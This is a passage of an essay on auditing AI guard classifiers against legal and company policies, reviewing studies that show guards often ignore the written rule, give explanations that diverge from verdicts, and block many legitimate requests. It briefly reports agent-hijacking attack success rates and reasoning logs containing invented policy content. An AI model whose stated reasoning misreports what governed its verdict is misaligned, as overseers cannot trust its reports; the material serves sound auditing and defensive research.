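A better policy would include the missing elements, but its readers could still disagree about what the words mean. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement among language models. The researchers rewrote 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 as rules of the form "Your response must…". They drew 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges between people and a chatbot. Five open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters then judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations and the five most disputed rules to the full 5,000.

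The models all judged the same conversations against the same rule text. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For some rules, including one that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 percent.

These figures count a single dissenter out of five as disagreement, so they don't distinguish a four-to-one split from a three-to-two split. The rules are also vaguer than most criminal statutes, and the five models were general-purpose models, not guard classifiers. A policy about retention periods would surely produce less disagreement. Still, even if an auditor finds a policy clear, the guard may interpret it differently.

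He and colleagues also found that when a narrow and a broad reading of a rule gave opposite verdicts, all five models favoured the broad reading on average, though not for every rule. Criminal courts often do the reverse, resolving real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If guard classifiers also favour broad readings, a policy copied word for word from a criminal statute might flag conduct that a court would allow.

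To measure disagreement more finely, the team used entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of readers who give verdict y. With two possible verdicts, the entropy H is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. For a panel of five that splits four to one, H is about 0.72.

They then tried to reduce the disagreement by rewriting the rules. This experiment replaced the panel with a single model, which they prompted with twelve different methods of legal interpretation, such as keeping closely to the text or looking to a rule's purpose. In one version, a smaller model looked at three disputed conversations and proposed ten new wordings in each round, and the team kept whichever wording produced the least disagreement. In another, they trained the smaller model by rewarding it for agreement and penalising it for long edits. The best revisions had these results on the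 5,000 conversations:

| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
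| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An entropy of 0.413 is about what would result if one of twelve methods disagreed with the rest in every conversation. At 0.033, that would happen in only about one conversation in twelve. This is a large improvement, but the team did not test whether the new wordings would also make five different models agree.

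Some of the agreement also seems to have come from changing what the rules require. In the first three rows of the table, a duty to do something good became a duty not to do something bad. A reply about pancakes does nothing to oppose torture, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether it met the original rule, but it plainly doesn't promote torture. Seven people checked the revisions for changes of meaning, and most saw no substantial shift in the selected wordings. A lawyer might be stricter, since "oppose" and "do not condone" are different obligations. Replacing the GDPR's "no longer than necessary" with "90 days" similarly removes nearly all the disagreement by changing the rule, and someone then has to check that the new rule still satisfies the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts need not match what the rule's author intended.

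The other remedy was to leave the wording alone and tell all five models which method of interpretation to use. On each of the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, without this instruction. Most methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

### Vague laws and vague policies

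A defender of guard classifiers can reply that the same criticism applies to law. Words such as "dishonest", "reasonable" and "necessary" are imprecise, and lawyers argue about what they mean. If vagueness makes a guardrail illegible, then no guardrail that takes its rules from the law can be fully legible, whether or not a neural network applies those rules.

He et al. accept that legislators sometimes leave words open on purpose, either to win enough votes or to allow for cases they can't foresee. Courts can strike down a law for being too vague, as the US Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies, but plenty of vague language survives.

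He and colleagues answer that legal systems have institutions that constrain how vague words are interpreted. Courts follow earlier decisions and explain their rulings, and higher courts can correct them. Lawfare's workshop proceedings similarly list established processes for settling disputes about meaning among the law's advantages over moral principles. He and colleagues find no comparable safeguards in how developers train models on written principles. Their claim does not cover guard classifiers, so it is worth checking whether a guard's operator could provide equivalent safeguards.

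Reasons are the easiest to imitate, at least superficially, since reasoning guards write some out, though single-pass guards don't. However, courts are less open about their reasons than the argument suggests. The Lawfare proceedings cite scholarship finding that judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. In a serious English fraud trial, a jury usually decides whether the defendant was dishonest, and juries give no reasons. An appeal court can instead examine the judge's directions to the jury. A guard classifier's closest equivalent to those directions is the policy in its prompt. Reviewing that policy is worthwhile only if its text affects the classifier's verdict, which an auditor has to establish by experiment.

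The labelled examples work partly like precedent, since earlier decisions shape later verdicts. But a lawyer can cite a precedent and argue that the present facts differ. This isn't possible with a classifier, because nobody can identify which one of its thousands of examples settled the verdict. Retraining may also reverse an earlier result without anyone noticing. Kolt and colleagues describe research on collections of past decisions that could guide AI systems in new cases. More simply, an operator could keep a file of cases its lawyers have settled, run every new version of the guard on them, and record any verdict that changes. An auditor can ask whether such a file exists.

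Appeals are harder to reproduce. A customer whose request the guard blocks may be able to complain to a human reviewer, which many companies could arrange cheaply. This review resembles a legal appeal only if the reviewer can overturn the verdict and the ruling affects later cases, through an amended policy or new training data. Without such a change, the guard will repeat the mistake. Violations that the guard misses are worse, because the person whose data a company has kept for 400 days probably doesn't know about it and so can't appeal.

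The operator can also state a method of interpretation in the policy. Otherwise, the operator in effect leaves the choice to the model. The Lawfare proceedings discuss whether a law-following AI should follow a law's text or its purpose, and Kolt and colleagues treat this as a decision designers must make. Either choice has a drawback. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent that aims at the letter of the law will find the nearest strategy that technically complies, while one that aims at its spirit needs the kind of moral judgment that law was supposed to replace.

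The objection shows that legibility comes in degrees, and that a fair auditor shouldn't demand more certainty from a classifier than from a court. It doesn't show that the two are equally legible. A defendant can find out how courts have applied "dishonest" and contest a misuse of the word. Someone flagged by a guard classifier can find out how it has applied a term, and contest a misuse, only if the operator has built a way to do so.

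### Duties that a programmer can write down

The problem hardly arises for some duties, because a programmer can write the rule as code. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They checked whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement in the policies of three test suites for AI agents, covering customer service, an in-car voice assistant and medical records. After excluding sentences that weren't really requirements, they found that code could enforce 93 of 126, or 74 percent. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

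The remaining requirements concerned things like tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation and common sense. One policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a programmer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". That rule would be easy to read, but it would turn away a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

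The 74 percent figure comes from company-style policies, and a language model wrote the medical one, so it is not an estimate for statutes. The GDPR is probably harder to formalize. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the regulation's open-textured language, cross-references and exceptions, and proposes that experts check any rules a model drafts from it. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate GDPR articles into executable rules. The models did well with rights and duties that have a clear trigger, but badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions, and duties that people breach by doing nothing.

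Keeping a record too long is a breach of that last kind. A check that runs whenever the agent acts will never catch the 400-day record, because the record just sits there. The 90-day rule therefore has to run on a schedule, perhaps every night:

delete if (personal data) and (age > 90 days) and not (needed for a legal claim)

Code can't draw a line that defines fraud or defamation, because no program can compute dishonesty or establish that a rumour is false. It can still reduce the opportunities for both. A company can allow refunds only to the card used for the purchase, or hold any message that names a living person until an editor approves it. These rules will stop some honest transactions and miss some frauds, but anyone can see what they do.

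Recent systems give some idea of how well this works for agents. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Their program examines each action before the agent carries it out:

allow = (some permission applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no error occurred)

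The last condition means that missing information blocks the action. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy, a guarantee that no learned classifier offers. In simulated customer service with five models, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbade, and guarded agents carried out none. When the program also showed the agent which rule it had broken, the share of tasks completed fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

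Strict permissions can reduce an agent's usefulness far more. In a second test, which included attempts to hijack the agent, Sankar's team let the agent read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the success rate of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In telecom, where harmless tasks seldom involve changes, they succeeded as often as before. The program could not stop attacks in which the agent's reply was harmful but the agent took no forbidden action.

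The proof also takes the coded policy as given, so it would not expose a mistake made in turning the written policy into code. A language model drafted the code and people corrected it. Sankar and colleagues coded only the parts of each written policy that a check on actions can enforce. The largest of the five models judged the agents' conduct, including its own, against the full written policy. It flagged 6.5 percent of guarded conversations, compared with 9.7 percent of unguarded ones. Some of those flags were the model's errors, and others concerned requirements that the code left out.

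*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract rules from a policy, then checks mechanically that each rule can work. This check matters because translation can introduce errors. One draft rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent did anything, which blocked the tools that identify customers. With the finished rules, the share of state-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for an airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for a retail agent. The rules came from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve.

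The airline policy lets passengers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin while keeping their flights, but the finished rule blocks this. It turns "basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a ban on every use of the tool that changes reservations. Yu and colleagues had also written rules by hand to check the automatic ones against, but the handwritten version makes the same mistake, so comparing the two could not reveal it. A frontier model detected the error when it judged the refusals against the full policy. An auditor could have found it by reading the rule beside the policy, without running anything. A learned guard might make the same error, but it would have no written rule for an auditor to read.

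Exact enforcement is a further difficulty because, according to the Lawfare proceedings, comprehensive automated monitoring could give force to rarely enforced GDPR rules in ways legislators never intended. A clerk who finds a record on day 91 may ask a colleague whether anyone still needs it, but the nightly program deletes it without asking. The company therefore has to write any discretion it wants into the rule as an exception.

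### The facts that the code takes as given

The retention rule has three inputs. One is the age of the record, which a program can calculate from dates. Another is whether a legal claim needs the record. That depends on someone having entered the claim in the system, and a programmer must choose what happens if nobody has. The rules in Nguyen and colleagues' study treat any unlisted fact as not established. Under that convention, the program would delete evidence whenever a lawyer forgot to enter a claim, risking a breach of the duty to preserve it. Blocking deletion until someone supplies the fact would leave records in place for years, risking a breach of the duty to delete them.

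The remaining term is "personal data", which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A database column of email addresses is easy to classify. A free-text note that "the man with the red van rang again about his divorce" is harder, because the answer depends on who else could work out which man it was. A company with many such notes will probably use a learned classifier to find them. If the classifier finds 90 percent of them, the deletion rule will miss the other 10 percent, even though its arithmetic is correct.

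In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) show how such errors carry through. They coded parts of four GDPR principles: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. The data minimisation rule, for example, compares the list of data in a request with the list of data allowed. If a shop's support agent may use only an email address and an order number, a request that also includes a date of birth fails. The erasure rule forbids disclosing a person's details after a deletion request. A company can add further clauses for the GDPR's exceptions to erasure, such as a legal obligation to keep the data.

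When the program had perfect information about which kinds of data each message contained, it caught every violation in the test and flagged no harmless traffic. Kahani and colleagues then introduced artificial errors. With a 10 percent chance of missing each kind of data, the program missed up to 12 percent of real violations, depending on the agent and the principle. With a 10 percent chance of detecting data that wasn't there, it flagged up to 16 percent of harmless conversations. At error rates of 50 percent, those maximums rose to 60 and 54 percent. Missed data did not affect the purpose limitation rule, which depends on a label for each tool's purpose and not on the message's contents. The experiment does not show how often a real detector would make such errors, because the one it used was a simple pattern-matcher.

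People had also made legal judgments before the code ran, such as deciding that support staff need only an email address and an order number. As a check, Kahani and colleagues gave the text of the GDPR articles to the same model that ran the agents and had it identify violations. Its answers matched their own test for violations in 88 percent of cases overall but only 71 percent for consent. They attribute the lower figure to real uncertainty about when a new use of a support channel requires consent.

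Sankar and colleagues' proof has a similar limit. It covers whether the program required a record of the customer's confirmation, but not whether that record matched the conversation. In their experiments, a language model created the record from the conversation and sometimes made mistakes.

An auditor who receives a coded rule should mark each input as a measurement, a human entry or a model's judgment. The auditor can check a comparison such as "more than 90 days" just by reading it. A model that decides what counts as personal data is effectively a guard classifier, and the auditor has to test it like any other.

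## Testing whether the classifier applies the written rule

An auditor can test a guard classifier by giving it cases with known answers and counting its correct verdicts. A high score is some evidence that the classifier applies the written rule, but a classifier could also score well without using the 90-day limit, by learning only how overdue records are usually described.

This makes little practical difference until the rule changes, so a tester has to change the rule and keep the case the same to find out whether the rule affects the verdict.

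### Removing the rule

In August 2026, Sadhu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on OmniCompliance, a collection of cases from 20 domains, including the GDPR, American health privacy law, cryptocurrency regulation and the content policies of companies such as Reddit. Each case has a rule, a scenario and an outcome. The team deleted the outcome from every case because it often reveals the answer, for example by mentioning a fine.

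They used a probe for this experiment, because a probe is cheap enough to rebuild many times. They averaged a language model's activations over compliant cases, did the same for violations, and took the difference:

d = (average activations for compliant cases) − (average activations for violations)

The numbers in d serve as the probe's weights, so a higher score means that the case looks more compliant.

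The team measured performance by AUROC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen violation as worse than a randomly chosen compliant case. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

| Text given to the probe | AUROC, average of 20 domains |
|---|---|
| The scenario with its own rule | 0.952 |
| The scenario alone | 0.955 |
| The scenario with another rule from the same domain | 0.955 |
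| The scenario with a rule from a different domain | 0.955 |
| The rule alone | 0.563 |

Removing or replacing the rule caused no statistically significant drop in any of the 20 domains, while removing the scenario caused a significant drop in 19 of them. When the team repeated the rule deletion with four larger models, two showed no significant drops, and the other two showed drops in two domains each, with average changes below 0.004.

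Sadhu and colleagues built a new probe for each row of the table, so the experiment shows that the rule adds nothing a probe of this kind can use on these cases. It doesn't directly show what a commercial guard will do when an operator edits the policy in its prompt, so an auditor would need to test that separately.

### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

The cases partly explain the result. Each OmniCompliance scenario comes with one rule and one fixed label, so a detector that has learned to recognize descriptions of misconduct can be just as accurate without using the rule.

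The team tested how far such shortcuts go with a bag-of-words model. It counts the words in a text, ignores their order, gives more weight to rare words, and learns which words tend to accompany violations. It cannot compare 400 with 90, but on OmniCompliance it still reached an AUROC of 0.896 with the rule included and 0.931 without it.

Sadhu and colleagues examined six more public compliance benchmarks and concluded that four of the seven, including OmniCompliance, can't be used to determine whether a detector applies rules, because simple word counts do about as well as their probe or better. On DynaBench, which pairs conversations with lists of rules, a bag-of-words model given only the conversations scored 0.982. On AIReg-Bench, where human experts judged 120 pieces of documentation, word counts from the documents alone scored 0.957. The non-compliant documents apparently differ in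 style as well as substance, a problem that careful expert labelling can't fix.

SafePyramid has the opposite weakness. A bag-of-words model that received only the rule scored above 0.90, while one that received only the conversation scored 0.5. Apparently the chatbots in that dataset broke some kinds of rule far more often than others. The team considered a fifth benchmark borderline and accepted two as sound. One of those two is IFEval, where a program checks whether a reply followed its instructions. A bag-of-words model scored only 0.574 on it.

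None of this proves that a particular guard uses the shortcuts. A guard from another company has usually never seen the labelled benchmark cases that the bag-of-words model learned from. On DynaBench, the shortcut vanishes when the model learns from the official training set instead of from part of the test set. Five existing detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.57 there, so they weren't exploiting it. The policy-reading guard Latent Policy Guard may have relied on similar cues, since it scored 0.68 with the correct policy, 0.69 with an unrelated one and 0.91 with none. But Sadhu and colleagues ran it with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and they suggest that it scored lower with a policy mostly because the policy text crowded out part of the conversation. The problem is most serious when developers train and test a guard on cases from the same source, as they often do.

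An auditor can check with little work whether a guard's test score is evidence that it uses the written policy. If a vendor reports an AUROC of 0.96 on its own test set, the auditor can train a bag-of-words model on part of that set, without the policy, and test it on the rest. If this model also reaches 0.95, the vendor's figure is no evidence that the guard uses the policy.

### The crossed test

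Sadhu and colleagues also built a test in which neither the rule nor the case alone is enough to determine the answer. The retention example illustrates how it works. Rule A requires a company to delete a customer record within 90 days. Rule B requires it to keep the record for at least 365 days, as a tax or banking law might. The company kept one record for 400 days and deleted another after 60 days.

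| | Kept for 400 days | Deleted after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B: keep for at least 365 days | Compliant | Violation |

A rule-blind detector gives the 400-day record the same verdict under both rules, so it is right once and wrong once. The same happens with the 60-day record. It gets exactly two of the four cases right, whatever its verdicts are, and never the whole set. A detector that looks only at the rule does no better. Someone who tosses a coin for each case gets the whole set right with a probability of

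(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25 percent

A detector that is consistently rule-blind will therefore do worse than chance on whole sets.

The test has 200 sets from eight domains, and most people would find them slightly harder than the retention example. In one set, one rule lets a bank use simplified checks for dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the other rule swaps the two limits. The two cases are a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. The detector has to find the type of account, pick the limit for that type, and compare it with the balance. A program calculated the labels from the numbers, without human judgment. Bag-of-words models scored exactly 0.5.

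An earlier version shows why the design needs two cases as well as two rules. It paired a single scenario with a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. A probe trained on such pairs reached 0.943 with Llama-3.1-8B, but it could have done this just by associating permissive wording with the label "compliant". On the crossed sets, the same kind of probe on the same model reached only 0.616. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a related measure for images, in which a guard gets credit only if it judges the same image correctly under two policies that require different verdicts.

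These are the results on the crossed sets:

| Detector | AUROC | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words model | 0.500 | 0% |
| The team's probe, built from OmniCompliance cases, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed sets themselves | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two fixed-taxonomy guards | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| An activation-based detector from another research group | 0.498 | 0% |
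| Latent Policy Guard, a policy-reading guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, answering with one token | 0.507 | 0% |
| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The best trained probe beat chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 16 percent. So the model's activations contain some information about how the rule relates to the case, but far too little for a compliance check.

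Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard failed because the rules, which they never received, were outside their scope. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta evaluated each Llama Guard model under the same taxonomy it was trained on, so the published scores don't show how well the model would adapt to a changed policy.

The same explanation does not hold for Latent Policy Guard (LPG), which Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) designed to apply whatever numbered list of rules an operator supplies. Sadhu and colleagues gave it the rules through its custom-policy channel, and it got two of 200 sets right.

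### Other experiments with changed rules

Before building LPG, Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness in other models. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. The verdict changed in 64 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82 percent when the model reasoned first. It changed in only 36 percent for DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply custom policies.

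The same experiments also provide evidence against the simplest version of the rule-blindness claim. When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 percentage points because the models mostly defaulted to "safe". The models need a policy to flag much, but they are far less sensitive to which rules it contains.

Research on language models as judges of other models' answers supports the same conclusion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the grading criteria while keeping the answers fixed. The verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of pairs with Gemma and 32.2 percent with LLaMA, two families of open-weight models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked their quality by hand. A few may not have been true opposites, but that could hardly explain most of the verdicts that didn't reverse.

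Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited the texts under judgment instead of the criteria. Seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit made no relevant difference, but only 0.319 for responding when it did. They often detected when a claim became broader, but mostly missed when it became more definite. A judge that ignored relevant changes would also look consistent, so stable verdicts are easy to mistake for careful ones.

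*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports the closest independent result for probes. Schwarz tested five probes on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on ordinary test data but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs. At their original thresholds, they caught at least 94 percent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones. Schwarz did not vary a written rule, so this does not replicate the crossed test, but it does suggest that the probes mainly detect risky topics. That matters for legal guardrails because a compliance officer asking about data deletion will often sound much like someone planning to break the rules.

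Developers who train on disagreement between policies make the best case for fast guards. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that their training method teaches CoPE to interpret a policy instead of memorising it, and they report accuracy equal to or better than that of frontier models in seven harm areas. Sadhu and colleagues did not test CoPE, Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is too early to say that every policy-reading guard is rule-blind. All three have open weights, and running the crossed test on them would be a fairly small project.

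### Reasoning before the verdict

The last two rows of the results table show the same model judging the same cases under the same rules. It got no sets right when it had to answer with a single token, but about three-quarters of them right when it could reason first.

Sadhu and colleagues describe the second run as a random sample of 40 sets, but no whole number out of 40 gives the reported 74.4 percent. The percentage and its confidence interval, 58.9 to 85.4 percent, both fit 29 sets out of 39, so the count probably leaves out one set. The researchers used one prompt and one random seed, and they didn't give the single-token judge a comparable amount of computation.

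This shows that the task is solvable, so faulty sets can't explain the single-token results. It doesn't show that reasoning guards are reliable, because about a quarter of the sets in this run still contained at least one wrong verdict. If errors were independent, a judge that was right about 93 percent of the time would get all four verdicts right in roughly 75 percent of sets (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75). Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, and current reasoning models would probably do considerably better.

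Sadhu and colleagues tested three stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only on the earlier pairs with a single scenario. These models judged both members of a pair correctly less often than the small judge did. A model can score well on that test just by reacting to permissive wording, so a low score is hard to interpret, and Sadhu and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the stronger models are more rule-blind.

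The most quoted figure for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's reasoning guard, is the larger model's "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3 percent, reported in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every one of them. The figure therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the model's individual verdicts were wrong.

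If the model judges each policy correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy on k policies is

multi-policy accuracy = pᵏ

OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it combined. If it combined five, a p of about 86 percent would give 46 percent, and with ten, p would have to be about 93 percent. These are rough estimates because errors are probably not independent. On the same test, the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking got 43.2 percent and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner got 52.2 percent.

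*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a similarly strict test that better shows where such guards fail. Models must name every rule that a conversation broke, and they get credit only for the exact set. The simplest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions. The hardest level keeps this structure but uses invented concepts, so a model has to rely on the definitions in the text.

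| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| With invented concepts as well | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Statutes are full of exceptions, so the drop from 38.6 to 2.0 percent is worrying for legal use, but most of that drop disappears when the guard checks one rule at a time along with the provisions that affect it. So an operator should send the retention rule together with its exception for lawsuits, and leave the rest of the company's policy out of that prompt. Somebody has to work out in advance which provisions belong together, which a lawyer could do once for each policy.

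The bottom row matters too, because the law often gives ordinary words unusual meanings. Under the GDPR, merely storing data counts as "processing" it. A guard that uses the everyday meaning will make mistakes even though the legal definition is in its prompt.

Zhang and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 very little on independent rules and more on the harder levels. On independent rules, a common mistake was to match a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. Models often applied an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked other facts that ruled it out. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which language models produced, although human experts agreed with more than 90 percent of the labels they reviewed. The shortcut in SafePyramid's rules could only have raised the scores, so it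 doesn't explain why they are low.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The more accurate guard may therefore be the one whose verdicts depend less on the written policy. If the rules rarely change and the company mainly wants to catch violations, it may sensibly choose the trained classifier, but it then has weaker grounds for saying that the guard applies those rules.

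### When the explanation and the verdict come apart

Many guards provide some explanation, but accepting it as proof that the rule affected the verdict is risky. LPG, for example, does most of its reasoning in ten "latent tokens", lists of numbers that nobody can read as text, and then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". Li and colleagues present the policy number as a way to preserve auditability without the delay of written reasoning.

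Sadhu and colleagues tested the value of these citations on 200 violations from the crossed sets. Each policy list contained the applicable rule and four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 of the violations. In the conditions where the team checked its citations, LPG gave the correct rule's position in the list 91 to 95 percent of the time. The team then edited the lists for those 182 cases.

| Change to the policy list | Correct response | Share of verdicts that changed to "safe" |
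|---|---|---|
| Replace the violated rule with its permissive counterpart | Change to "safe" | 7.1% |
| Delete the violated rule | Change to "safe" | 44.5% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | Keep the verdict | 2.7% |

In the retention example, replacing the rule would mean changing the limit so that 400 days became lawful. LPG would usually still flag the record and cite the clause that now permits it. The citation would correctly identify the clause that governs the case, but the verdict would be wrong.

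Oddly, deleting the rule had a much larger effect than reversing it. A plausible explanation is that LPG checks for a rule on the same subject as the case and, if there is one, relies mostly on how bad the case sounds. Sadhu and colleagues overstate their result when they write that deleting the rule leaves accuracy unchanged for every guard they tested, since LPG responded to deletion in 81 of 182 cases. The replacement test is the stronger evidence because it keeps the length and subject of the list nearly constant and changes only what the rule allows.

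Some explanations, like Llama Guard's category codes, can't have influenced the verdict because they come after it. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a guard that takes its verdict from the first token and then writes an explanation if the operator asks for one. That explanation may still help a moderator review the case. The team also trained the larger version of the guard on cases with altered policies, which should help it follow new rules.

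A reasoning guard generates its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning could affect the verdict. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it is supposed to interpret. OpenAI chose not to train the model to produce a particular kind of reasoning, partly because doing so might make it less useful for monitoring. A log might therefore contain a company limit of 30 days when the limit in the prompt is 90. An auditor can catch this by comparing the log with the prompt, and should do so for a sample of cases.

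The reasoning can also be correct and the verdict wrong. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, distinguish two forms of this mismatch. In under-enforcement, the guard notes that the record is 400 days old and the limit is 90, and then answers "safe". In over-enforcement, it explains why the record is permitted and then answers "unsafe". They measure consistency as

S = λ × (how well the reasoning applies the policy) + (1 − λ) × (how well the verdict follows from the reasoning)

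where λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. To improve S, they gave a large model the policy, a case and the correct verdict, and had it write the reasoning. They kept the examples that scored well and trained a smaller guard on them. A further stage identified the model's internal components that contribute most to the reasoning and to the verdict, and trained the guard to preserve the relation between them found in consistent examples.

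For a guard with 7 billion parameters, average consistency on harmful prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.39, apparently on a ten-point scale. Most of that gain came without the extra stage, which raised the score from 9.11 to 9.39. Both kinds of mismatch became less common, and detection improved.

This work is useful, but a high consistency score is limited evidence that a guard applies the written rule. Language models did the scoring, and Wang and colleagues want more validation by people. The model that wrote the training examples was also given the correct verdict in advance, so the guard learned from justifications of known answers. More importantly, the experiments measured harm detection under a general safety policy and didn't test whether verdicts changed when individual rules were reversed. A guard could classify a scenario without applying the rule, generate reasoning to fit that classification,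 and still give a verdict consistent with the reasoning.

Reasoning may also leave out the step that decided the case. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) studied judgments in which the criteria conflict and the written instructions don't rank them. In 29.8 percent of such cases, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave a definite verdict without stating the extra assumption it needed. Suppose a policy says both "delete within 90 days" and "preserve evidence for lawsuits", without ranking the two. If a guard flags a record needed in court and cites only the deletion rule, its verdict depends on a legal choice that appears in neither the policy nor the log.

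### Running the test in an audit

An auditor can build crossed sets from a company's own rules. For a policy-reading guard, the auditor chooses a rule, writes a plausible opposite, finds two cases whose correct verdicts reverse when the rules are swapped, and runs all four combinations. The rest of the prompt and the reasoning setting should stay exactly as they are in normal use. The reasoning setting matters because the same judge got none of the sets right without reasoning and about three-quarters with it. If the guard gives reasons, the auditor should save them and check whether they also change with the rule.

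Llama Guard and classifiers trained from a constitution have to be retrained to apply a new rule, so the auditor can change the case instead of the rule. For example, the auditor can test records that are 89 and 91 days old, or two 400-day-old records, only one of them subject to a lawsuit. If the verdicts change where the policy requires, the auditor has some reason to trust the classifier under the current rule. After an amendment, the company has to retrain the classifier and someone has to repeat the test.

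The crossed sets of Sadhu and colleagues all depend on comparing numbers, a task that a coded rule does better. A guard that fails them is unlikely to apply wording such as "no longer than necessary" correctly, and even one that passes may not. To test such wording, lawyers would have to write the opposing rules and agree on the four labels, and some sets would probably have to be dropped because the lawyers disagreed.

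## Measuring error rates and what a sample can prove

An auditor needs to know how often a guard classifier is wrong, because even one that follows the written rule can make many mistakes in daily use. A classifier that ignores the rule's wording may also make few mistakes as long as the rule stays the same. Vendors usually report one or two percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing how common violations are, how many cases the vendor tested and who labelled them.

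### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose an agent handles a million exchanges in a month, and 100 of them break a rule. Its guard has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.05 percent. The guard catches 90 violations, but it also flags about 500 of the 999,900 permitted exchanges. Only 90 of its 590 flags are correct, so its precision is about 15 percent.

In general,

precision = r × v / (r × v + f × (1 − v))

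where r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and v is the share of exchanges that are violations. If one exchange in 100 broke the rule instead of one in 10,000, the same guard would have a precision of about 95 percent. On a test set made up half of violations, it would reach 99.9 percent. Many test sets do contain a large share of violations, because that makes it cheaper to measure recall. An auditor should therefore disregard the precision a vendor reports on such a set and recalculate it with an estimate of v for the company's own traffic.

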